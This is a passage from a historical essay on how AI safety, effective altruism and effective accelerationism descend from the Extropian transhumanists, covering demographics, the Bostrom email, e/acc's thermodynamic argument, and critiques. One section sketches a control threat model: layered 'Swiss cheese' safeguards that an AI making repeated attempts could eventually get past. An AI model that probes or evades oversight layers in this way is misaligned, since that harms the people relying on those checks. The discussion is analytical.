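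The way men treated women on the early lists explains part of the difference. In *Re: Where are the Women?* (1998), Kathryn Aegis writes that she was the first woman to post to an early transhumanist list. At least fifteen men told her they didn't want girls there, and two asked the list's owner to remove her. The owner and many other men defended her in a fight that lasted about two weeks. Over the next two years she heard from many women who had read the transhumanist and Extropian lists for a while and then left. Most of them mentioned misogyny, and some had received crude advances.

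LessWrong's shortage of women is weak evidence of inheritance from the Extropians, though it could have come from their list along with the taste for blunt argument. A 2011 survey of Wikipedia's editors found that only about 9% were women, and Wikipedia did not descend from the Extropians in a comparable way. Unpaid argument on the internet seems to have attracted mostly men wherever it took place.

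Effective altruism recruited through universities and charities as well as blogs, and it has a larger share of women. Women made up 26% of respondents in 2024, slightly above their share of recent American computer science degrees and well below their share of philosophy degrees. The share of men fell from 76% in 2014 to 68% in 2018, then barely changed, reaching 69% in 2024.

Recent recruits to effective altruism include more women than earlier ones, which could mean that the movement now attracts more women or that women leave sooner. Students also make up a smaller share of the movement than they once did, and the average recruit is now about 28, so a change in university recruitment is only one possible explanation. The most important question here is whether AI safety fellowships bring in more women than the old lists did, and answering it would require many years of figures from the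 fellowships.

The racial mix has changed a little more steadily. White people were 83% of respondents in the effective altruists' 2018 survey and 75% in 2024. In LessWrong's 2011 survey they were 86%, and four of the 1,090 respondents were black.

### Politics and religion

Libertarians lost their majority much sooner than men did. They were 56% of the Extropians who answered the 2002 poll, but only 23% of WTA members in 2003. Hughes included people who called themselves European liberals in the 2003 figure, which is 17% without them. The polls were about a year apart and the groups shared members, so the gap can't reflect a general change in opinion. People with different politics had joined different organisations, though both were still overwhelmingly male.

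A 2012 survey of transhumanists by the Terasem Movement, itself a transhumanist group, had a similar result. Most of the 818 respondents were white, male, educated and non-religious, but no political camp had a majority, according to an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directed. The following year, IEET surveyed its own supporters. They leaned left, but Hughes still wrote of the need to reach beyond a "male white/European base".

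*Survey Results* reports that 45% of LessWrong respondents were libertarians in what appears to be the 2009 survey. By 2014, 25% were. Both surveys are rough, but the decline came years before MIRI started asking governments for a treaty. If the figures are right, most of MIRI's likely supporters were already comfortable with government before MIRI changed its mind about regulation. Among effective altruists, 7% were libertarians in 2024.

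The survey of effective altruists can also, unusually, be used to distinguish people who changed their political views from people who dropped out. The organisers could trace 228 people who described themselves as left-wing in 2022 and answered again in 2024, and about 27% of them chose centre-left the second time. Respondents on the left, centre-left and centre dropped out at similar rates, so the movement's recent shift towards the centre seems to come at least partly from people changing their answers.

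Transhumanist ideas also appealed to some religious people. In the WTA's surveys, 93% expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention, but nearly a quarter described themselves as religious or spiritual. Hughes cites a separate study of 430 people in which a third of atheists and agnostics supported copying minds into computers, as did 10 to 20% of firm believers. Unbelief was common among transhumanists long before AI safety existed, but it is also common among scientists, so its presence in AI safety would be weak evidence that the field inherited it from transhumanism.

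Transhumanists and effective altruists share a concern for animals. In the WTA's 2005 survey, 81% said that their ethics covered the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds. In 2024, nearly half of effective altruists were vegetarian or vegan. Effective altruists could have got this concern directly from the philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* came out in 1975, rather than from transhumanism.

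### Bostrom's email and the list's attitudes

No survey asked the Extropians of the 1990s about race. The disputed evidence is an email Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old student, during a discussion of whether to speak bluntly even when it offends people. As an example, he gave an offensive claim about black people's intelligence, which he said he liked and thought true. He added that he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear. He said that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might not work with outsiders.

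In his apology of January 2023, Bostrom called the email disgusting, said it did not represent his views, then or now, and said he had also apologised within a day of sending it. He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some differences in cognitive ability, and left it to others to debate whether genes also played a part. Many readers thought this last remark spoiled the apology, because he had not clearly retracted the email's claim along with its insult. His defenders replied that he was declining to judge a question outside his field.

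The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words, and effective altruists then argued over whether the Centre had gone too far. Oxford condemned the views in the email while it investigated, and eventually decided in Bostrom's favour. Its verdict was only about him, so it isn't evidence of what the other subscribers thought.

Émile Torres treats the email as representative of the whole tradition. The strongest support for this reading is Bostrom's own remark about his audience, many of whom he expected to approve. But he misjudged them badly enough to apologise almost at once, and his remark described their taste for provocation rather than measuring their beliefs about race.

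A dispute in 2000 shows more about the wider movement. Hughes had discovered that a site full of neo-Nazi propaganda belonged to a ring of linked transhumanist websites. According to Hughes, most people on the ring's mailing list abhorred Nazism, but some sympathised with the site's attacks on political correctness, and others defended its place in the ring on free speech grounds. The ring's owner refused to expel the site and shut down the ring instead. A replacement ring banned racist sites. In February 2002 the WTA, with Bostrom as its chair, voted that doctrines of racial superiority were incompatible with transhumanism.

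Most transhumanists in that dispute did not share the site's views, but many were reluctant to exclude someone for holding them. That reluctance probably did more than agreement to keep racist claims circulating. It would also have made the lists less welcoming to the people those claims were about.

### Do demographics affect which risks people study?

Some critics think the makeup and origins of AI safety help explain why its researchers worry more about extinction than discrimination. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI safety researchers treat some people's well-being as if it were humanity's, so that harm to black people counts as "bias" and never as catastrophe. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race, and none named black communities.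 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro put each paper in a single category, and defined research on discrimination as ethics and research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe as safety. A paper about racial bias would therefore rarely have been classified as safety, whoever wrote it. Another of their findings doesn't depend on this classification. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, in any category, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

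Machine learning researchers in general also neglect race. By the paper's figures, about 114 of the 67,582 papers outside the ethics conferences focused on it, or one in 590. One in 270 safety papers mentioned race, though a mention is a much lower bar than a focus. Silva and Oduro did not record who wrote the papers, so their study can't show whether a more diverse field would choose different subjects.

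The Extropians are a problem for the demographic explanation. They were at least as male as today's AI safety community, but Hughes observed that they mostly dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. Evidently, the same sort of people can worry about extinction or dismiss it. The transhumanists were not all optimists, either. In the survey that Reynolds described, 90% of the sample was male, and almost a third of respondents expected new technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040.

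Surveys of the American public support the same conclusion. White men tend to be less worried about technological hazards than women and non-white people, and women tend to be more worried about AI than men. If AI safety researchers simply shared the attitudes of their demographic group, we would expect them to be less worried about AI than most people.

Background seems to affect which present-day harms people notice. Joy Buolamwini, a black computer scientist, began testing commercial face-analysis systems after face-detection software failed to detect her own face. She and Timnit Gebru then showed that several such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A white researcher could have run the same tests, but would have been less likely to discover the fault by accident.

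Nobody can discover extinction risk through personal experience in this way, so researchers have to rely on argument. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present dangers by saying that once we are all extinct, other issues cease to matter. That is true whoever says it, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is or how much effort should go to each problem. People with different experiences might reasonably judge both differently.

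Any such effect may depend more on who does the research than on who belongs to the wider community. Among effective altruists in the 2024 survey, men were more likely than women to be pursuing careers in research or earning money to give away, while women were more likely to be building organisations, working in communications or running the community. If AI safety divides its work in the same way, women make up a smaller share of the people choosing its research questions than of the wider community.

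## Effective accelerationism and its shared ancestry with AI safety

Most Extropians looked forward to superintelligence and spent little time considering how it might kill them. AI safety grew out of the minority who worried about this. Since 2022, a movement called effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", has promoted an enthusiasm similar to the majority's. Its members want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible.

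Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began among pseudonymous Twitter users. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, July 2022) set out its theory and pointed readers to an earlier post by "Swarthy" as the original. The name plays on effective altruism, whose "anti-AGI factions" Jezos and bayeslord opposed.

In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* introduces him as the former head of quantum deep learning at Google's experimental laboratory, X. Verdon had left to found Extropic, which designs chips that generate random numbers from the random jitter of electrons. Many AI methods need large quantities of random numbers, and ordinary chips spend energy computing them. In October 2025 Extropic estimated, from its own modelling rather than a finished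 product, that its design could match a graphics chip on a simple image task with about a ten-thousandth of the energy.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and his co-author start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter receiving energy from outside can rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, life does this by reproducing, intelligence helps living things find more energy, and companies and states are larger organisms that compete for it. They therefore see capitalism as a form of intelligence, and think accelerationists should help the process along.

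*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies this as the core of the movement: one simple principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, countries and markets included. The theorem behind it is narrower. It compares a process with its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For a burning match the ratio is too large to write out, which is why ash never turns back into wood. But the theorem doesn't rank one forward process against another, so it gives no reason to favor a forest over a forest fire, since both produce entropy. Extending England's physics to intelligent life, and from there to stock markets, is an analogy.

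Even a correct prediction about the universe wouldn't establish what people should do. Verdon and bayeslord ask people to follow the "will of the universe". A commenter under their post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

Effective accelerationists base their argument for free markets on biology. According to Ronald Fisher's theorem on natural selection, average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms growing at 1% a year and half from firms growing at 3%. As the faster firms take over, the industry's growth rate rises from 2% by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two halves grow at 0% and 4%, the industry's growth rate rises four times as fast. Accelerationists reason that regulation slows progress because it reduces variance. This argument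 works when one competitor's failure leaves the others standing, but AI safety researchers worry about a failure that would bring down the others too.

The movement gained a wealthier advocate in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) says the manifesto made him a de facto spokesman, and that e/acc implies deregulating the technology industry, above all AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies.

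### The Extropian Principles and the e/acc notes

Much of this would have been familiar to readers of the Extropians list. The table compares the version of the Extropian Principles that More posted in July 1996 with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

| Subject | Extropian Principles, 1996 | E/acc notes, 2022 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Expand into the universe and advance without end | Spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is | Match |
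| Markets | Prices carry more information than any experts could gather | Markets find what is useful; officials' models are too simple | Match |
| Evolution | Mindless matter gave rise to brains, and people should quicken the process | Matter gave rise to life, minds and capitalism, and people should quicken the process | Match, except for the physics |
| Government | Power shared among autonomous agents | "Network states" competing for members | Match |
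| Whose good | The individual's lifespan, intelligence and freedom | The growth of civilisation and intelligence | Differ |
| Successors | People who have transformed themselves | Conscious intelligence of any kind | Differ |
| Caution | Careful development of powerful technologies | Letting the market find uses is much better than "fear-mongering" | Differ |
| Faith | No trust in outside forces to solve our problems | "Having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" | Opposed |

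The matches don't prove that one text descends from the other, because both rest on older ideas. Friedrich Hayek made the argument about prices in 1945. More's 1996 reading list included *Order Out of Chaos*, a popular book by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers on how order arises in systems far from equilibrium. Someone who had read Hayek and that book could have written much of either column.

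The Extropians shared the accelerationists' lack of allegiance to biology, which the accelerationists thought set them apart from transhumanists. In 1996, More looked forward to moving personalities out of biological bodies and to "merging with our intelligent technology". The real difference is that More's posthumans would once have been people, perhaps the same people who subscribed to his list, while Verdon would also welcome machines that had never been people.

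That makes it important whether the machines would be conscious. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but have no conscious experience, because conscious ones would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, identifies this claim as a crux and rejects the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness at all. He does care, but he relies on evolution to produce it. He offers no evidence that consciousness helps a system acquire energy.

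### Borrowed names and documented influence

The e/acc notes credit several people, none of them an Extropian. One footnote says that Nick Land had already emphasised capitalism as a form of intelligence, and the notes' hoped-for "technocapital singularity" also echoes his vocabulary. Land was a philosopher at Warwick University in the 1990s, where he and others developed the original accelerationism, a half-occult theory that capital and technology should race beyond human control. He later moved to China and turned to the anti-democratic right. Ecstatic Integration calls his theory a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism, which is a fair comparison but not evidence that he learned from the Extropians.

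Andreessen also credited Land. His manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Land, Kurzweil, Beff Jezos, bayeslord, David Friedman, the economist Julian Simon and John Galt, the hero of *Atlas Shrugged*. More is not on that list, but his own reading list included *Atlas Shrugged*, Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* and Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*. The two movements had these libertarian books in common, which is a good reason for them to sound alike.

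Verdon's company is called Extropic. "Extropic" was the Extropians' own adjective, and More uses it in the title of his newsletter. The word is unusual enough to be fairly good evidence that Verdon had come across the Extropians, but it doesn't show which of their ideas, if any, he took.

In October 2024 More published an essay tracing e/acc's "unacknowledged roots" to Extropianism and several singularitarian writers, according to his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He corrected e/acc's claims about transhumanism and criticised its injunction to follow the will of the universe, but still judged the movement "more right than wrong". He also proposed his own branch, "long/acc", for accelerating life extension. More has a personal interest in this account, since it would make him the movement's neglected founder. Other veteran transhumanists had already welcomed e/acc. Turing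 Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, published in December 2023, approves of its "radically libertarian slant" but acknowledges more moderate views in practice.

These endorsements came after the movement had begun. AI safety's descent from transhumanism is much better documented, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky went from the list to the new institutions. Nobody is known to have moved from the list to e/acc in the same way, so the evidence supports only a connection through shared books and a borrowed word.

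### Four veterans argue in January 2026

Yudkowsky, More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg met online on 9 January 2026 for an unmoderated discussion. The host, the Human+ AI Project, was not neutral and accused Yudkowsky's side of "treating speculation as prediction". Peter Voss, who once employed Shane Legg, introduced the speakers.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is a report by a self-described transhumanist who felt he was watching an Extropian revival. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording. Both agree on the main positions. Most of the detail comes from the summary, so the speakers' exact words are less certain than their views.

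More argued that not building AI would also lead to deaths, because AI might have saved people from ageing. Bostrom's paper on timing gives this argument a mathematical form. More added that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban on AI, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to human freedom.

Max More also doubted that many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people. He thought they might settle for good enough results or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky answered that a system with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a system with one goal would. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, and still won't give you a billion dollars. Yudkowsky's argument works even if the AIs have different goals, as long as none of them cares about people. More's hope requires at least some of them to care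 about people or to gain from dealing with them. Neither man had evidence from systems powerful enough to settle the question.

More's other doubt was about language models, which he thought were running out of good training data and had produced nothing truly novel. This doubt has held up poorly, since the trends that Chan and colleagues described in September do not look like those of a technology at its limits. It also weakens his main argument, because if language models can't lead to superintelligence, halting them would delay fewer cures, though they would also be less dangerous. More began a series on the Singularity in *Extropic Thoughts* in June 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

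Sandberg took the risks seriously but thought that imperfect protection might be enough. He favoured the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several layers of safeguards each have holes, but the holes rarely line up. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. An AI that could try 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and layers with a common flaw would fail together. Sandberg conceded that such defences eventually fail, and saw the practical question as whether people could add layers fast enough.

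He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which needed control from the top, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep tolerable without such control.

Yudkowsky considered AI at least as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He said that any superintelligence built as a "black box", whose workings its makers could not understand, would end badly. When Vita-More asked what he would do about countries that broke an agreement, he imagined the United States and China banning the technology and North Korea building it anyway. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than nuclear retaliation. According to Mindplex, he would call that a success even if it started a conventional war, provided humanity survived.

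Sandberg thought treaties were more powerful than they look, because dull bureaucratic documents do change how states behave. He worried, though, that AI keeps getting smaller and more efficient, while enriching uranium still takes a large plant that inspectors can find.

Sandberg and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about copying human brains into computers, an old Extropian hope. Sandberg saw this as a slow but workable route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky could imagine a hundred "extremely paranoid" copied people altering one member of the group, studying the result and continuing step by step. He trusted this more than building a new mind because people can at least start out friendly.

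Yudkowsky told the others that they differed in their predictions, not their values. That is mostly true of him and More, who both want people to live much longer, but some of the group's disagreements were about values. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's forecast of a ban's effects and still agree with More that it would take away too much freedom. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the machines' own preferences, which she called "bilateral alignment". Sandberg pointed out that natural selection had "totally lost control" of humans, with richer results than it was selecting for, and suggested that AI might similarly outgrow its makers' aims. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also horrifying, and that he didn't want to bet on a blind process.

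### What the two camps share

Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* imagines a map of ideologies five feet across, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics, which deals with present harms, about three feet from both. The map is a good guide to what people in each camp expect. Verdon and Yudkowsky both think that superintelligence is possible and will decide the future of civilisation. Yudkowsky expects it soon. Verdon's notes give no date, but he considers it close enough to fight over policy now. Both hope that intelligence from Earth will one day spread through space.

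Not every accelerationist expects the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky fears. In June 2023 Andreessen wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and his manifesto describes machines that work for us. He expects AI to be an extremely useful industry, and he disagrees with AI safety partly over whether such a superintelligence will exist.

The two camps want opposite things. Accelerationists expect competition to produce good results by default, so they see government interference as harmful. Yudkowsky expects extinction by default, so he sees government intervention as a way to save everyone. They also disagree about whether machines should replace us. Verdon would consider flourishing machine successors a continuation of evolution, while Yudkowsky would consider it a catastrophe if everyone now alive were killed, however much energy the machines captured.

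### Buterin's middle position

Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, the MIRI donor, replied with an essay titled "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had been enormously good for people and that delay has costs. But he thought AI might be an exception, because it could produce a new kind of mind that displaces humans as the dominant species. He proposed "d/acc", where the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development.

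Buterin's d/acc proposal is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help readers spot false claims. A world with plenty of these could tolerate more freedom, because a single malicious person could do less damage. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom had recommended choosing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called "differential technological development". Part of d/acc can therefore be traced to the transhumanists more clearly than e/acc can.

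D/acc addresses More's fear of a global authority better than it addresses Yudkowsky's fear of AI. Filters and vaccines protect people against an engineered virus whether a terrorist or a machine made it. They protect much less against an opponent that can outthink the defenders and look for whatever they missed. Buterin hoped that people might keep up by merging with AI through brain implants, but these may come too late. He later proposed an emergency cut in the world's computing power, thereby admitting that defence might not be enough.

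### Washington in 2025 and 2026

Accelerationists had an early advantage over AI safety advocates in United States politics. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The next month Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

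Allies of the effective accelerationists tried to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the measure. Many of its opponents cared more about children's safety, artists' rights or the powers of the states than about human extinction. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Both sides then turned to election spending. A political fund called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, including Joe Lonsdale, the investor who had interviewed Verdon. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. Leading the Future is better evidence of support for the accelerationists' policies than of their philosophy's influence,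 because a venture firm with large stakes in AI companies would probably lobby against regulation even if it rejected that philosophy.

In May 2026, RealClearBooks described e/acc as popular with Silicon Valley technologists and the new right. Four months later, Trump signed the White House accord. The accord does not halt training, so it falls far short of what Yudkowsky wants. But its voluntary controls are still a form of "risk management", which Andreessen listed among his enemy ideas.

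## How critics, historians and insiders judge the inheritance

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who tested face-analysis systems with Buolamwini, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, describe a movement they call TESCREAL. The name stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (roughly, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in this movement, though Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI and Andreessen calls slowing it down a form of murder.

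### From eugenics to the AI laboratories

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres asked why so many companies treat artificial general intelligence as an obvious goal. They trace the values behind that goal to Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper, explains that they distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, in the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the second, which Gebru and Torres say includes transhumanism, proponents hope to do so with genetic engineering and other new technologies.

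Gebru and Torres also make an argument about safety. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine meant to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, and think companies use the language of "safe AGI" to escape accountability. This argument doesn't depend on any link to eugenics or the Extropians.

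The historical claim is a chain, and some of its links are much stronger than others.

| Claimed link | Main evidence | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Eugenics to transhumanism | Haldane and Julian Huxley, two early transhumanists, both supported eugenics | Well |
| Early transhumanism to the Extropians | A shared name and the aim of redesigning human beings | Partly |
| Extropians to AI safety | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their institutes | Well |
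| AI safety to the laboratories | Legg's career, early investors, Altman's own account | Well for the founders, less well for today's spending |
| Eugenics to biased AI systems | The same groups suffer | Poorly |

Bell and Taillandier confirm the first link. Haldane thought eugenics could prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" and encourage exceptional people to have children. But he attacked mainstream eugenicists for using outdated biology to make class and racial inequality look natural.

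The second link is weaker because the Extropians held the opposite view of state power. The eugenics programmes that sterilised people against their will needed a state to decide who could reproduce, whereas More wanted no state to decide what people did with their own bodies. Gebru and Torres can reply that the Extropians kept the aim of producing better humans, and that private choices may still exclude disabled people from the future. That is a serious objection to human enhancement, but it differs from the objection to forced sterilisation that most readers will associate with the word "eugenics".

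Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that these ideologies are "a central reason" why OpenAI and DeepMind are trying to build AGI. The best support for this comes from Sam Altman, who posted in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI to stop, but the claim about DeepMind's funding matches the record.

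The founders' beliefs explain less about what happened next. Microsoft and Google had ordinary commercial reasons to fund AI once it worked. AI researchers also had the goal before they could have got it from transhumanists, since the Dartmouth workshop that launched their field took place in 1956, a year before Huxley published the essay that popularised the word "transhumanism".

Gebru's own research weakens the case for the last link. She and Buolamwini tested face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and none of the systems was an attempt at AGI. Their errors probably came from training photographs with too few dark-skinned women. If AI products can discriminate without the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies, discrimination in a newer product is weak evidence that those ideologies caused it.

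Silva and Oduro extend the thesis from the people building AGI to the people trying to make it safe. They describe AI safety as having deep ties to eugenics, and follow Gebru and Torres in comparing its hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse to Christianity. They also argue that its way of calculating catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks AI companies publish. Those frameworks typically set thresholds for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks and for automated AI research. The influence explains only part of that list. Concern about automated research descends from Good and the singularitarians, but governments worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks long before the AI safety field existed.

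### Gleiberman's Trojan horse

Gebru and Torres think effective altruists belong to an ideology. Gleiberman makes the stronger claim that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" that its leaders and funders use to bring transhumanist aims into respectable philanthropy.

Gleiberman coined the word "transhumanitarianism" for transhumanism presented as a way of saving lives, and describes two versions. One promised benefits. In 2006, for example, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so helping to cure ageing would save more lives than anything else, including feeding people who were starving. The other stressed danger, and she thinks it worked better because nobody could accuse it of naive optimism.

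She calls the technique "inoculation", a term she takes from the media scholar Vincent Mosco. Admitting a project's faults in advance makes it harder to attack. Bostrom warns that superintelligence might kill everyone and concludes that people must build it carefully. A critic who calls it dangerous finds that Bostrom has already agreed, and the debate shifts from whether to build it to how.

There is good evidence that the aims persisted. In 2015 Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. Gleiberman compares Extropian goals from 1988 and 2003 with the projects Bankman-Fried's Future Fund wanted to support in 2022, and finds that much of the agenda is the same. Some of the people were the same too. Toby Ord wrote a paper with Bostrom on human enhancement in 2006, three years before he co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the first effective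 altruist organisations.

Gleiberman's companion paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), appeared in a peer-reviewed series. The "Trojan horse" paper is a draft chapter that only the chair of her institute's research commission had vetted. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* brought her argument to more readers by quoting her later dissertation. In the dissertation, she writes that effective altruism operated on two levels "from the beginning", one focused on global poverty for the public and new recruits, and the other on the transhumanist agenda for the core.

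The phrase "from the beginning" is the weak point in Gleiberman's account. Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's best-known charity evaluator, was still criticising the Singularity Institute in 2012 and changed his mind only later. Someone secretly planning to bring transhumanism into charity is very unlikely to have started that way. The account fits Ord and some of the other Oxford founders better, since they knew Bostrom's ideas from the start, though people who begin with the easier of two beliefs are not necessarily hiding the other.

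The dates are a problem for the inoculation argument. In 2002 Hughes proposed winning over the public by answering its fears about safety. But Bostrom had already argued for caution in the 1998 thread with Yudkowsky, where he was writing to fellow transhumanists rather than to a sceptical public.

It is also hard to say what could count against Gleiberman's argument, because she can treat a transhumanist's praise of AI as enthusiasm and the same person's warnings as inoculation. The best test is whether anyone would give up the technology. Gleiberman wrote in April 2023 that effective altruists considered a ban on superintelligence wrong-headed. Within a year MIRI was asking governments for a halt. She could correctly answer that MIRI still hopes for a superintelligence one day, but warnings meant to disguise that goal would be of little use if they delayed it for decades.

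Her argument works better against Anthropic, which warns that its products could be catastrophic and keeps making more powerful ones. The effect Gleiberman describes doesn't require anyone to lie. Anthropic's warnings may be sincere, but they also help the company present itself as the responsible developer.

### What the historians find

Apolline Taillandier, whom Gleiberman thanked for comments on her paper, also sees concern about extinction as part of transhumanism's history, but explains it without claiming that it was a disguise. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* covers a range of transhumanist visions, from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. In some, people become posthuman by using enhancement technologies ethically. In others, the main task is to reduce existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term. On this reading, Bostrom changed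 transhumanist doctrine as well as its public image, including what transhumanists hoped for and feared.

*"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) examines mainly American writing since the 1960s about cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. It distinguishes three ideas of how a posthuman future would come about. In the Promethean idea, individuals are free to remake themselves. In the spontaneous idea, markets put scattered knowledge to use, and in the scalar idea, everyone's interests are rationally added up over the long term. More's spontaneous order clearly fits the second idea, and Bostrom's sums of future lives fit the third. These two can conflict, because someone who trusts the market to find the best future has no reason to let a utilitarian calculate it.

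Taillandier and Duncan Bell show how large that conflict became. More's wing rejected state sovereignty, while Bostrom wanted global governance of technology through a mixture of states and markets. Using a single acronym for both sides hides this disagreement about who should have power. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly calls transhumanism "schismatic" and says that More is trying in vain to defend his own version, when better-known thinkers such as Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict its core tenets.

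Bell and Taillandier find that, despite their diversity, most transhumanists would rather re-engineer human beings than design better institutions, and that socialists and liberals alike gave a scientific or economic elite the job of choosing humanity's priorities. The first trait can fairly be called technical solutionism, the habit of treating a political problem as one that the right engineering will solve. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan had both traits, since a few programmers would start an AI that settled politics for everyone. The case that AI safety inherited something objectionable is stronger here than with eugenics, because the plan is in writing and its author founded the institute that was going to carry it out.

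Burden and colleagues instead describe speculation maturing into an academic discipline. They place the turning point in the 2000s, when researchers began using decision theory and probability to reason about AI. One of their examples is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Bostrom had made much the same point to the Extropians in 1998, so the idea predates the academic work that made it more exact.

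The history also comes from inside the field, in a book co-edited by Martin Rees. In 2003, Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. His path from that view to the Cambridge centre supports the claim that the field became more respectable, but it doesn't show that the arguments became rigorous at the same rate. Burden and colleagues admit that a central assumption, that a superintelligence would maximise a utility function, doesn't describe humans, the only general intelligence we know.

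Other researchers now routinely mention the ancestry. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that AI safety originated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) turned their concerns into a technical agenda. This slightly overstates the continuity, because the 2016 paper left out many of those concerns.

### Salons, children and a bungle

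Anders Sandberg, who belonged to most of these circles, thinks of them as intellectual salons, where people came for the conversation and did not necessarily leave with the same opinions. The quarrels on the list support his view. But the Extropians also had numbered principles, an institute and a recruiting message, which salons usually lack.

In "Extropia's Children", a series published online in 2022, the novelist and software engineer Jon Evans traced the list's members and ideas into LessWrong, effective altruism and cryptocurrency. His method finds connections that institutional histories miss, but it shows poorly how typical they were, because a writer who starts with today's influential people and works backwards will find that the mailing list they belonged to when they were young mattered. Histories of AI safety repeatedly discuss about a dozen of the roughly 2,000 authors in the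 list's archive.

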